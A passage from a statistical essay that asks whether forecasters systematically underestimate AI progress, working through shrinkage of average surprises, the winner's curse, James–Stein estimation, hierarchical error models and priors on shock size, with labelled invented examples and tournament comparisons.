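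A very large miss can make up for a small effective sample only if the forecasters' stated spread was about right. If it was, a surprise of 6 is about 245 times as probable with a bias of b = 1 as with no bias, a higher ratio than ten ordinary questions would usually provide. If the spread should have been three times as wide, the ratio falls to 1.8. A surprise of 6 is also about 12,000 times as probable if the forecasters were unbiased but stated a spread three times too narrow as it is if their spread was right and their bias was 1. The MATH miss is therefore strong evidence that the forecasters were overconfident, but much weaker evidence that they would be too slow again.

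## How far should the estimated bias be pulled back toward zero?

The simplest estimate of a group's bias is its average surprise. That estimate is usually too far from zero, because the largest averages mostly come from rounds in which a shock pushed in the same direction as the bias. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the average by a shrinkage factor, a number between 0 and 1, which pulls the estimate back toward what we would have expected before seeing the data.

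### Why a noisy average overstates the bias

Even forecasters with no bias will have an average surprise somewhat above or below zero in any one round. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) show in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that an estimate of something that is really zero will miss by about 0.8 standard errors on average. A group's average surprise can therefore exaggerate the size of its bias, even though over many independent rounds it would be too high about as often as too low.

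The overstatement gets worse when people pay attention only to striking results. Suppose a group has a real bias of 0.5 and its average surprise has a standard error of 1. The average will be statistically significant at the 5% level only about 8% of the time. When it is significant, its size will be about 2.4 on average, nearly five times the real bias, and it will point the wrong way about one time in eleven. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, and van Zwet and Cator prove that it is worst in studies with the least power to detect a real effect. A single round of AI forecasts has little power, and people mostly discuss the rounds with big misses.

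### The shrinkage factor for one round

Suppose that before seeing a round, an observer thinks forecasting groups' biases follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Shared shocks follow a bell curve with standard deviation σs, and question-specific errors follow one with standard deviation σu. The average surprise over n questions, ȳ, then has variance τ² + σs² + σu²/n. The three terms come from the bias, the shock and the average question-specific error, respectively.

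If ȳ is large, the observer could explain it entirely by bias, but that would take an unusually biased group. Explaining it entirely by a shock would take an unusual shock. The most probable explanation has some of each, so the best estimate of the bias lies between zero and ȳ. For bell curves, the best guess for each part is the total multiplied by that part's share of the variance:

estimate of b = ȳ × τ² / (τ² + σs² + σu²/n)

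The fraction is the shrinkage factor. After the observer sees the round, the variance of their belief about b is τ² × (1 − shrinkage factor).

Van Zwet and Cator derive the same factor for any noisy estimate and point out that whether the raw or the shrunken estimate is right on average depends on what we hold fixed. An observer of AI forecasts knows the average but not the true bias, so the relevant comparison fixes the average and considers all the biases that could have produced it. In that comparison, the shrunken estimate is right on average and the raw one is too far from zero. The raw estimate is right on average, and the shrunken one too close to zero, if we instead fix the true bias and imagine many rounds.

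If the prior is right, shrinkage also removes the winner's curse, which is the overestimate that comes from picking out a group because its average was large. It doesn't correct for picking out the worst misses within a round, because ȳ is then no longer the average of the whole round.

As n grows, σu²/n approaches zero and the shrinkage factor approaches

τ² / (τ² + σs²)

Adding questions from the same round cannot raise the factor above this limit. With τ = 0.5 and σs = 1, the limit is 0.2, so the observer should attribute at least 80% of the average surprise to something other than bias.

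### An invented example with twenty questions

As an invented example, suppose τ = 0.5, σs = 1 and σu = 1, and twenty questions in one round have an average surprise of 1.5. The error correlation is then 0.5 and each surprise has a variance of 2, so these forecasters also state spreads that are somewhat too narrow.

An analyst who treats the questions as independent divides the whole variance by 20, which gives 0.1. The shrinkage factor is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1), or 0.71, so the estimated bias is 1.07. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.27, which puts the estimate four standard deviations above zero, so the analyst is nearly certain that the bias is positive.

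An analyst who allows for the shared shock divides only the question-specific variance by 20. The variance of the average is then 1 + 1/20 = 1.05, so the shrinkage factor is 0.25/1.30, or 0.19, and the estimated bias is 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The probability that the bias is positive is about 74%, up from 50% before the round. This analyst attributes 1.15 of the average surprise of 1.5 to the shock and 0.06 to the question-specific errors.

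The table shows what each analyst would conclude from the same average surprise of 1.5 if the round had a different number of questions.

| Questions in the round | Bias, if independent | Chance it is positive | Bias, with a shared shock | Chance it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 64% | 0.17 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 93% | 0.26 | 72% |
| 20 | 1.07 | over 99.9% | 0.29 | 74% |
| 100 | 1.39 | over 99.9% | 0.30 | 75% |
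| No limit | 1.50 | 100% | 0.30 | 75% |

The two analysts would adjust the group's next forecast by very different amounts. Suppose the group's median for METR's time horizon is 24 hours, with the same spread as in Cotra's forecast. Adding 0.29 spreads raises the median to about 28 hours, and adding 1.07 raises it to about 45 hours.

The two analysts would also make different forecasts for the next round. If it has another twenty questions and an independent shock, the first analyst gives a 99.5% probability that the average surprise will be positive again, while the second gives 60%. After Prieto published the tournament analysis, Metaculus opened a similar question about where the outcomes of future AI benchmark questions would fall, on average, in the crowd's distributions.

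### Is zero the right centre?

The prior doesn't have to be centred on zero. If its centre is m, the estimate becomes

estimate of b = m + shrinkage factor × (ȳ − m)

In the example, the shrinkage factor of 0.19 leaves 81% of the weight on the prior, so the estimated bias depends heavily on the prior's centre, m. Setting m to 0.3 raises the estimate from 0.29 to 0.53 and the chance that the bias is positive to 88%. Setting m to −0.3 lowers them to 0.05 and 54%.

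A prior centred on zero assumes only that, before seeing the round, we have no reason to expect bias in one direction more than the other. It doesn't assume that the bias is zero. With τ = 0.5, it gives a 32% chance that the bias is larger than 0.5 in absolute value. Anyone who has a reason to expect one direction should use a different centre, but that reason has to come from outside the round. Moving the centre to 0.3 because of the misses, and then applying the formula to the same misses, counts them twice.

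The complaint is still partly right. Two people whose priors are centred on 0 and 0.3 will be 0.24 apart after seeing the round, so twenty questions reduce their disagreement by only a fifth. They need evidence about the centre from other forecasts.

Earlier AI forecasts mostly support centring the estimate of bias near zero. The Metaculus questions showed no bias when pooled, and Levermore (2023) found that the 2016 survey would have scored worse if every date had been 1.5 times sooner or later. If a milestone has a steady yearly chance of arriving, arriving at two-thirds of the median wait is a surprise of only about 0.33, so a consistent error of that size would be a modest bias.

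These reassuring results need shrinking too, because the outcomes within each round share a shock, just as the famous misses do. A group with a bias of 0.3 would look unbiased in a period when the shock was −0.3. With τ = 0.5 and σs = 1, a round that averages exactly zero reduces the standard deviation of plausible biases only from 0.50 to about 0.45.

The 2022 edition of the researcher survey suggests pulling the estimated bias toward a value above zero. In 2023, Asterisk counted nine milestones that AI had reached earlier than the survey's median dates and none that were late, though none could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024. ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine, so those five look like the effect of one shock.

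A better clue is that AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and three judges agreed that it met the survey's poker milestone, yet the median answer in 2022 was 2027. Later developments can't explain that error, so it reflects bias rather than a shock, unless respondents assumed that a milestone still on the list must be harder than it sounded. Asterisk suggests that people tend to name a reasonable-sounding number of years whenever they are asked, which would make their dates too late for milestones that are close. The typical milestone's median date did move three years later between 2016 and 2022.

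Forecasts of other technologies suggest the opposite bias. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. The institute attributes that result partly to questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, so the result is only weak evidence that people generally expect too much change.

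The centre also depends on who is forecasting. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18. A centre a little below zero would be sensible for them. For outside forecasters, zero is reasonable on a mixed set of questions, and perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 on benchmarks, where Prieto found underestimates. A centre of 0.2 would raise the estimate in the example to 0.45.

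### How wide should the prior be?

The prior's width matters even more than its centre. This table changes only the width, so the shared shock and the centre of zero are the same as before.

| Prior width (τ) | Shrinkage factor | Estimated bias | Chance it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 85% |
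| 2 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 90% |
| No limit | 1 | 1.50 | 93% |

In the last row, the observer has no prior opinion about the bias and doesn't shrink the average at all. Even then, the chance that the bias is positive is only 93%. Treating the questions as independent gives near certainty, but the questions are correlated, and no choice of prior would justify that result.

One way to choose τ is to consider how often outcomes would beat forecasters' medians under a given bias. If forecasters' spreads are right, a bias of 0.5 means that outcomes beat their medians 69% of the time over many independent periods, and a bias of 1 means 84%. About one group in twenty has a bias larger than 1 in either direction if τ = 0.5, and about one in three does if τ = 1. A rate of one in three would be surprising for people who forecast inflation every quarter and see their errors soon afterwards. It would be less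 surprising for AI forecasters, who have had few rounds to learn from.

The 2022 tournament offers a rough check, because its two groups faced the same shock and their average surprises still differed by 0.65. If the two groups' biases were independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the difference would have a standard deviation of 1.41 × τ, which suggests a τ of about 0.46. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on a single difference, and the 80% interval for τ runs from about 0.3 to 3.7. The groups may also share a bias, which would cancel out when they are compared and make the true τ larger.

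A τ between 0.25 and 1 seems defensible, with 0.5 as a working value. Over that range, the estimated bias in the example rises from 0.08 to 0.73. Uncertainty about the error correlation ρ matters less. With the total variance held at 2, lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.41.

### What the James–Stein result does and doesn't justify

A well-known argument for shrinkage needs no prior. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, using each measurement as it stands is not the best method. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, explains that if the measurements have bell-curve errors with the same known variance, pulling them all toward zero lowers the expected total of the squared errors. This holds whatever the true values are, even if the quantities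 are unrelated.

With three measurements, the method that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 multiplies each one by 1 − σ²/(sum of the squared measurements), where σ² is the error variance of each measurement. Suppose three groups of forecasters, each in its own independent round, have average surprises of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, and σ² is 1. The squares add up to 3.5, so the multiplier is 0.71 and the estimates become 1.07, 0.71 and −0.36.

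The guarantee doesn't cover one bias estimated from a single round. Vassend and colleagues explain that for one quantity, no method is at least as accurate as the plain average for every possible true value and more accurate for some, so whether shrinking helps depends on the true value. In the twenty-question example, the shrunken estimate has a lower expected squared error than the raw average if the true bias is between −1.25 and 1.25, and a higher one outside that range. Someone who rejects τ = 0.5 might still accept that a bias beyond 1.25 in either direction is unlikely, which is enough reason to prefer the shrunken estimate.

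The result also doesn't solve the problem if three or more groups forecast the same round. It guarantees a lower total error, but not a better estimate for each group, and each group's average measures its bias plus the shock they all faced. Statisticians often shrink estimates toward the average of all the measurements, as Bradley Efron and Carl Morris did with the early-season batting averages of 18 baseball players. For forecasters in one round, that average contains the whole shock, so pulling the groups toward it would leave the shock in every estimate.

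Some statisticians think shrinkage is legitimate only when prior information identifies a point to shrink toward. Forecast errors meet this condition better than batting averages do, because forecasters who state a median are aiming for an error of zero.

### How much should a few misses change our expectations?

Forecasters argued about this soon after the Hypermind results. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland reviewed his own record, including his poor forecasts for MATH and MMLU. A commenter replied that all the forecasts seemed to be wrong in the same direction, so human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than expected. Lifland answered that a few data points shouldn't change anyone's view too much. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence of the opposite error, and he didn't think MATH and MMLU were relevant enough to strongly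 outweigh it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is closer to the commenter's view and describes the underestimates as a "persistent pattern".

The commenter's argument assumes that the misses all went the same way. Most did, but the Hypermind contest's image benchmark was an exception. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023, but the percentiles it gives, which come from Steinhardt's own forecasts, don't show this. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Those are surprises of −0.23 and 0.41, which average about 0.1. Results like these reduce ȳ in the formula before any shrinkage.

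The next premise is that repeated misses reveal a habit. Under the formula, how strongly they do so depends on how many rounds they came from. Todd's review lists more misses from the latest 18 months. For example, most members of a forecasting panel expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. However long such a list grows, the shrinkage factor stays below its limit, because one faster-than-expected period could account for most of the misses.

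The next step in the argument applies the habit found on benchmarks to human-level AI. But the formula estimates b only for the kind of question that went into the average, and Prieto found errors in opposite directions for benchmarks and computing power. A temporary shock can also easily be mistaken for a habit. Prieto traced the largest overestimates of computing power to a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. A forecaster who treated those overestimates as a lasting habit would have been correcting for a temporary shortage.

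Lifland's side of the dispute is stronger, although its premises need some correction. "A few data points" is right if it refers to rounds rather than questions. The earlier Metaculus analysis is a fair reason to keep the centre near zero, but it also covers only a short period.

The conclusion that we should move only a little depends on τ. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had an average surprise of 1.40 on their four AI questions. If their spreads were right, τ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 give an estimated bias of 0.40 and an 83% chance that the bias is positive. That is a real adjustment, though far smaller than 1.40. With τ = 1 and the same ρ, the estimate would be 0.86. People who accept the same data and formula can therefore disagree by about a factor of two, depending on how common they think large biases are.

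A commenter asked Prieto whether the benchmark bias was real and persistent. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but did not take that as proof that Metaculus would keep doing so. The judgement about past forecasts concerns b + s, which a single round can establish quite well. Whether the underestimation continues depends on b and on whether forecasters learn from their mistakes.

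The commenter could still be right to expect human-level AI sooner even if forecasters have no bias, because a positive shock is real progress. When the best MATH score jumped to 50%, AI was closer to winning Olympiad gold than forecasters had thought, and an unbiased forecaster would have brought that date forward. Lifland moved his median for Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, and his median for AI that transforms the world from about 2060 to about 2050. He thought that the MATH result indicated faster progress for large language models and that he should trust his own scepticism a bit less. Only the second reason is about bias, so the shrinkage factor applies only to that part of the change. Lifland didn't say how much of the ten-year change came from each reason. He described his method as an intuitive adjustment for how surprising the result was, and said it felt very brittle.

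## Can a hierarchical model separate bias from a shared shock?

From a single round we can learn b + s fairly precisely, but we need a prior to split it into bias and shared shock. With several rounds and several groups of forecasters, a hierarchical model can separate the two better. It estimates error at several levels (forecaster, question, subject area, round) and uses the estimates at each level to refine the others. Economists developed a basic version for surveys in which the same people forecast the same quantities every year.

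### Panels of economic forecasts

Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, split each forecast error into three parts:

error = φᵢ + λₜₕ + εᵢₜₕ

Here i is the forecaster, t is the year they are forecasting, and h is how far ahead they are forecasting. The forecaster's bias is φ, which corresponds to b, and the individual noise is ε. The shock λ, which corresponds to s, is the combined effect of all unforeseeable events in the economy between the forecast and the outcome. It is the same for everyone who forecast that year at that distance. The model has no separate question-specific error, because everyone forecasts the same number and anything that moves it is part of λ.

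An economist first estimates φ by averaging each forecaster's errors over all the years. They then estimate λ by subtracting φ from each error and averaging the results across forecasters for each year. The remainder of each error is ε.

This invented example leaves out the noise:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A's error | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster B's error | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
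| Shock | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

With all three years, we get biases of 0.5 and 0.1. With only year 1, we can tell that the two biases differ by 0.4, but not how large either one is. The errors of 1.5 and 1.1 would fit biases of 0.5 and 0.1 with a shock of 1.0, biases of 1.5 and 1.1 with no shock, or any other split that keeps the same difference between the biases.

The method also assumes that the shocks average out to zero over the years in the sample. If the three shocks had been 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, both estimates of bias would have included their average of 0.8. This error tends to shrink with more years, but only slowly. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and there is no other noise, the estimated bias has a standard error of 1/√T after T independent years. Reducing it to 0.25 takes 16 years, and having an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.5 at the 5% level takes about 31.

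Forecasts of the same year made at different distances from the outcome share shocks, so they don't count as separate years. Suppose equal and independent shocks arrive each month. A forecast made twelve months before the outcome misses all twelve shocks, and one made six months before misses the last six, so the two errors have a correlation of 6/√(12 × 6), or 0.71. Davies and Lahiri's test of rationality allows for correlations across forecasters, years and distances, which goes further than Keane and Runkle's correction for errors that forecasters share.

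Economists can still learn more by pooling forecasts made at different distances than by testing each distance alone. In *An evaluation of the forecasts of the federal reserve*, Joutz, Clements and Stekler (2007) pooled the distances in the US central bank's internal forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1974 to 1997, and found evidence of systematic bias. They also found that the bank smoothed its inflation forecasts, revising them too little at a time, so that one revision helped to predict the next.

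Pooling can reveal a bias too small to detect at any one distance. Suppose the average error is 0.3 at each of five distances, with a standard error of 0.2. Each average is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant. If the five averages have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the pooled average has a standard error of 0.13 and is 2.3 standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which still isn't significant. Getting a standard error as small as 0.2 takes many years of outcomes. The study of the central bank had more than twenty years of them, and there is no comparable record for AI forecasters.

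### Bias, information and noise

Many forecasting questions have yes-or-no answers, so there is no numerical error to average. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model for such questions, which they call BIN. They imagine that each event has a hidden score Z\*, the sum of all the signals for and against it, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of the score, Z, and turns it into a probability. The hidden score has a variance of 1, and the model estimates three quantities for each group of forecasters:

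- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- noise = variance of Z − information

The paper illustrates the difference with a bet that two fair coin tosses will both come up heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should answer 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, and that variation is information. A forecaster who has seen neither toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36% instead of 25%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also answer 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

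The model has to assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise in order to separate these quantities. Forecasters who knew about their bias and noise would correct for them, and neither would appear in their answers. The model also needs many events, since a single wrong forecast could come from any of the three.

Satopää and colleagues applied it to a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each comparison between groups used 87 to 191 questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. They coded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and looked at forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved.

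Most groups expected too much change. For untrained people working alone, the estimated bias was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.65. The estimates imply an average forecast of about 38% for changes that happened about 19% of the time. Without the bias, the average would still have been 26%, because noise tends to pull an average toward the middle of the probability scale. Noise can therefore account for part of what looks like a directional error in a list of probabilities.

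Superforecasters had an estimated bias of −0.09, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.12, so they showed no clear tendency to expect too little change in this tournament. If they underestimate how fast AI progresses, that bias must be narrower than a general attachment to the status quo. The comparison is loose because these questions were open for at most 180 days, while the AI questions in the 2022 tournament ran for about three years.

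The paper focused more on how forecasters improve. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained individuals, and lower noise accounted for about half of the difference. Training meant to correct biases such as neglecting base rates also worked almost entirely by reducing noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averages of a crowd's forecasts also gain accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets reduce bias as well.

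BIN can't be applied to AI forecasts unchanged, because it treats events as independent once we know the forecasters' bias, information and noise. That was reasonable for questions ranging from the Syrian civil war to Arctic sea ice, and in simulations the model also coped with mild or moderate dependence. But suppose a new training method raises the hidden score of every AI question in a round by 1. The average impression will then be 1 too low, and the model will estimate a bias of −1 even if the forecasters have none. With a hundred such questions, the interval around that estimate would be narrow. Satopää and colleagues warn that economic events can be this closely dependent, and that asking about dependent events shrinks the effective sample.

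### A model for AI forecasts

A model for AI needs Davies and Lahiri's separate term for the shock, and it also needs terms for subject areas. For group g's forecast on question q, in area a and round r, we can write:

y = b₀ + b_g + b_a + s_r + s_ar + u_q + w_gq

The first three terms make up the bias b. The next two make up the shared shock, which can affect every area or only one. The last two make up the question-specific error, split into a part that is the same for every group and a part that differs between groups.

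| Term | Meaning | Data that inform it |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Bias common to all groups and areas | The overall average over many rounds |
| b_g | How much slower group g is than other groups | Groups that answer the same questions in several rounds |
| b_a | Extra bias in area a, such as mathematics | That area's average against other areas', over many rounds |
| s_r | Shock to all areas in round r | That round's average against other rounds' |
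| s_ar | Shock to one area in one round | The area's average in that round against its other rounds |
| u_q | Whatever is peculiar to the question | Differences among questions in one area and round |
| w_gq | Group g's own error on the question | Disagreement between groups about the same question |

Each kind of term follows a bell curve centred on zero, with its own standard deviation. The model estimates these standard deviations together with the terms, and they determine how much one part of the data influences the estimate for another. Suppose forecasters' bias averages 0.3 across areas and varies between areas with a standard deviation of 0.3. Coding forecasts have an average surprise of 1.0 over several rounds, with a standard error of 0.6. The coding average gets a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, so the estimated bias on coding is 0.3 + 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 0.44. If bias varied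 more between areas, the coding data would get more weight.

Sharing data between levels reduces the noise in each estimate, but it can't separate bias from shock. If we add 0.5 to b₀ and subtract 0.5 from every s_r, each predicted surprise stays the same. Only our assumption that shocks are centred on zero favours one version over the other, and it does so weakly when there are few rounds. The same problem arises within areas. If mathematics beats the forecasts by more than coding does in one round, we could attribute the excess to b_a or to s_ar.

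The existing forecasts make this harder because each round usually has different forecasters. Hypermind's contestants forecast in 2021, the tournament's participants forecast in 2022, and a different group answered the 2025 survey. A larger average surprise in one round could reflect a bigger shock or slower forecasters. The surveys of machine-learning researchers come closest to following one group over time, but their forecasts run for decades and so share most of their shocks. A model with all seven terms would therefore rely heavily on its assumptions to estimate most of them.

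### An invented example with three rounds

To see how much the shocks matter, we can ignore areas and consider a single group in three rounds of five questions each. The average surprises in the three rounds are 1.5, 0 and 1.0, so the overall average is 0.83. We keep τ = 0.5 and σu = 1 from the earlier one-round example, but there are now three shocks, one per round.

If σs = 1, each round's average has a variance of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 around the bias, and the average of three rounds has a variance of 0.4. The shrinkage factor is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.4), or 0.38. The estimated bias is 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.39, and there is a 79% chance that the bias is positive.

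If σs = 0.3, the variance of each round's average is only 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29, and the variance of the overall average is 0.097. The shrinkage factor rises to 0.72. The estimated bias is now 0.60, and there is a 99% chance that the bias is positive.

From the same fifteen surprises, an analyst would report a hint of bias in one case and near certainty of bias in the other. The three averages provide little evidence about which σs is right. The last column of this table shows how probable these averages are under each σs, relative to the best-fitting value (about 0.7).

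| σs | Estimated bias | Chance it is positive | Relative probability of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 99.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 99% | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 93% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 79% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 61% | 0.30 |

The data are only 1.3 times as probable with σs = 1 as with σs = 0.3. Someone who thought the two values equally likely beforehand would now give σs = 1 a probability of 56%, and would estimate the bias at 0.44, with an 88% chance that it is positive.

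A standard calculation without a prior gives the same impression. The three averages have a variance of 0.58, of which question-specific error should contribute about 0.2, so the best guess for σs² is 0.38 and for σs about 0.6. The 80% interval for σs runs from 0.23 to 2.3. More questions hardly help here either, because we are estimating how much shocks vary and have seen only three. If each round had five hundred questions and its average stayed the same, the interval would still run from 0.5 to 2.4.

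### Priors on the size of the shocks

A full hierarchical model needs a prior for σs itself. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, tried several such priors on an experiment in which eight schools coached pupils for a college admission test, to estimate how much the effect of coaching varied between schools. A flat prior, which treats all values of the standard deviation as equally likely, worked well with all eight schools. With only the first three, it left a long tail of implausibly high values. With one or two schools, it would have implied an infinite standard deviation.

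For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends a prior that falls off at high values. One option is the half-Cauchy, a curve that peaks at zero and has a long tail. The analyst sets its scale somewhat above the value they expect. In the three-school case, this prior removed most of the unrealistic tail and changed little at the low end. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. The half-normal is the positive half of a bell curve and falls off faster than the half-Cauchy.

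The inverse-gamma prior was also popular because it makes the computation easy. The version that people used as a neutral default has a sharp peak near zero. Gelman objects that data from a hierarchical model can never rule out a standard deviation of zero between groups, so the peak carries over into the results. A simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), also found that inverse-gamma priors usually gave more biased estimates of the standard deviation than half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy.

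A prior that puts σs too close to zero leaves almost no room for shocks, so the forecasters look certain to be biased. If the prior instead allows enormous shocks, the model attributes nearly everything to them and pulls the estimate of b too far toward zero. Applying several priors to the three-round example, and averaging over all values of σs, shows both effects.

| Prior for σs | Chance that σs exceeds 2 | Estimated bias | Chance it is positive |
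|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 23% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 5% | 0.42 | 86% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1% | 0.43 | 87% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.3 | under 0.1% | 0.59 | 98% |

The two middle priors give almost the same answer, but mainly because both have a scale of 1. An analyst who is convinced that shocks are small can use a scale of 0.3, and three rounds of data won't change their mind. *3 new priors you can’t do without, for coefficients and variance parameters*, another post on the same blog, recommends informative priors because real problems rarely have so many groups that almost any prior would work.

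Information about σs therefore has to come mostly from outside the three averages. One source is the error correlation, ρ = σs²/(σs² + σu²). With σu = 1, a σs of 0.3 gives a ρ of only 0.08. The range of 0.3 to 0.8 suggested earlier for language, mathematics and coding would put σs between about 0.65 and 2. As σs rises across that range, the estimated bias would fall from 0.45 to 0.13, and the chance that it is positive from 91% to 61%. A 99% chance is therefore hard to defend for questions of this kind, though the range for ρ is a judgement based on little data.

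Forecasts of other technologies could also help estimate the size of shocks in AI. Gelman analysed an experiment with nine standard deviations, several of which the data determined poorly. He gave them a common prior and estimated its scale from all nine, which removed many of the implausibly high values. Someone with forecasts about batteries, vaccines and solar power could do the same for the size of shocks in those fields and in AI. This would help only if AI resembles the other fields, and people who expect AI progress to be unusually jumpy would reject that assumption, with some justification after 2026.

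### Comparing two groups on the same questions

It is easier to learn whether one group is slower than another. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same four AI questions, so we can subtract one group's surprise from the other's. The common bias b₀, the area bias, both kinds of shock and the shared question-specific error all drop out:

difference = (b_super − b_expert) + (w_super − w_expert)

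The differences were close together, at 0.53 on MATH, 0.79 on MMLU, 0.68 on QuALITY and 0.63 on the Olympiad, and they average about 0.65. If we treated them as independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.05. Each group's own average surprise has a standard error of 0.79 at ρ = 0.5, about fifteen times as large. We can therefore be much more confident that the superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts did on these questions than that either group habitually underestimates progress.

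Part of the difference could reflect the superforecasters' confidence rather than how fast they expected progress to be, because a narrower spread turns the same miss into a larger y. If the whole difference came from spreads that were narrower by the same proportion each time, the superforecasters' surprise would be a fixed multiple of the experts'. But the multiple ranges from 1.5 on the Olympiad to about 5 on QuALITY. Subtracting the experts' surprise from the superforecasters' gives much steadier results, so the superforecasters probably did expect slower progress.

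The standard error of 0.05 is far too small, though, because the four questions are related and one belief could have produced all four differences. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the two groups' forecasts of the inputs to AI. The superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress works out to an efficiency gain of 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, and the experts' to 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold. The superforecasters' median for spending on the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Someone who expects less spending and slower algorithmic progress will naturally expect lower scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and a later Olympiad gold. The w's in the model are therefore correlated across questions, and the four differences may amount to little more than one observation.

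One such observation can't show whether the superforecasters are lastingly slower or just held a pessimistic view in 2022. Suppose groups' lasting biases differ from the common bias with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their temporary views in any one round vary by the same amount. These values are invented but not extreme. The estimated lasting difference is then about half of 0.65, or 0.32, and the chance that the superforecasters are lastingly slower is about 86%. We can learn even less about absolute bias from a single round, because that estimate also depends on the size of the shocks.

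The comparison also can't detect an error that both groups make. Hadshar sets both groups' expectations beside Epoch AI's estimates that spending on training was growing by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, and the experts about 6% to 20%. A group that looks good in the comparison may therefore still be underestimating, only by less than the other group.

On one later question, the order of the groups was reversed. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with superforecasters' results from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat those results, and the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By mid-2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters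 in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, but the superforecasters' own forecast looks closest. They know this subject unusually well, so the result may be a poor guide to how they forecast AI progress in mathematics or coding. It is still evidence against using the same b_g for every AI question, and a fuller model would let each group's bias vary by area.

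More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If it happens, the surprises will be about 2.3 and 1.3, and the experts will again have underestimated progress by less. But both groups made these forecasts in 2022, based on the same beliefs about spending and algorithms as the other four, so the result would only partly be a new test. New forecasts from both groups, on questions neither has answered before, would be a better test of whether the difference lasts.

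## Do misses after forecasters had updated count as fresh evidence?

Forecasters who miss badly usually find out, and they can adjust before their next forecast. If they then underestimate AI progress again, the new miss is better evidence of bias than more questions from the first period would be. This holds only if the two periods don't overlap.

### Why a new round is worth more than extra questions

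Suppose a forecaster learns in June that their last forecast was too low, and then makes a new one. If they use everything they know, the new forecast takes the old miss into account, and any remaining error comes from events after June that the old miss couldn't help predict. Call the old error e₁ and the new one e₂. The average of e₂ is zero whatever e₁ was, so the average of e₁ × e₂ is also zero, and the errors are uncorrelated.

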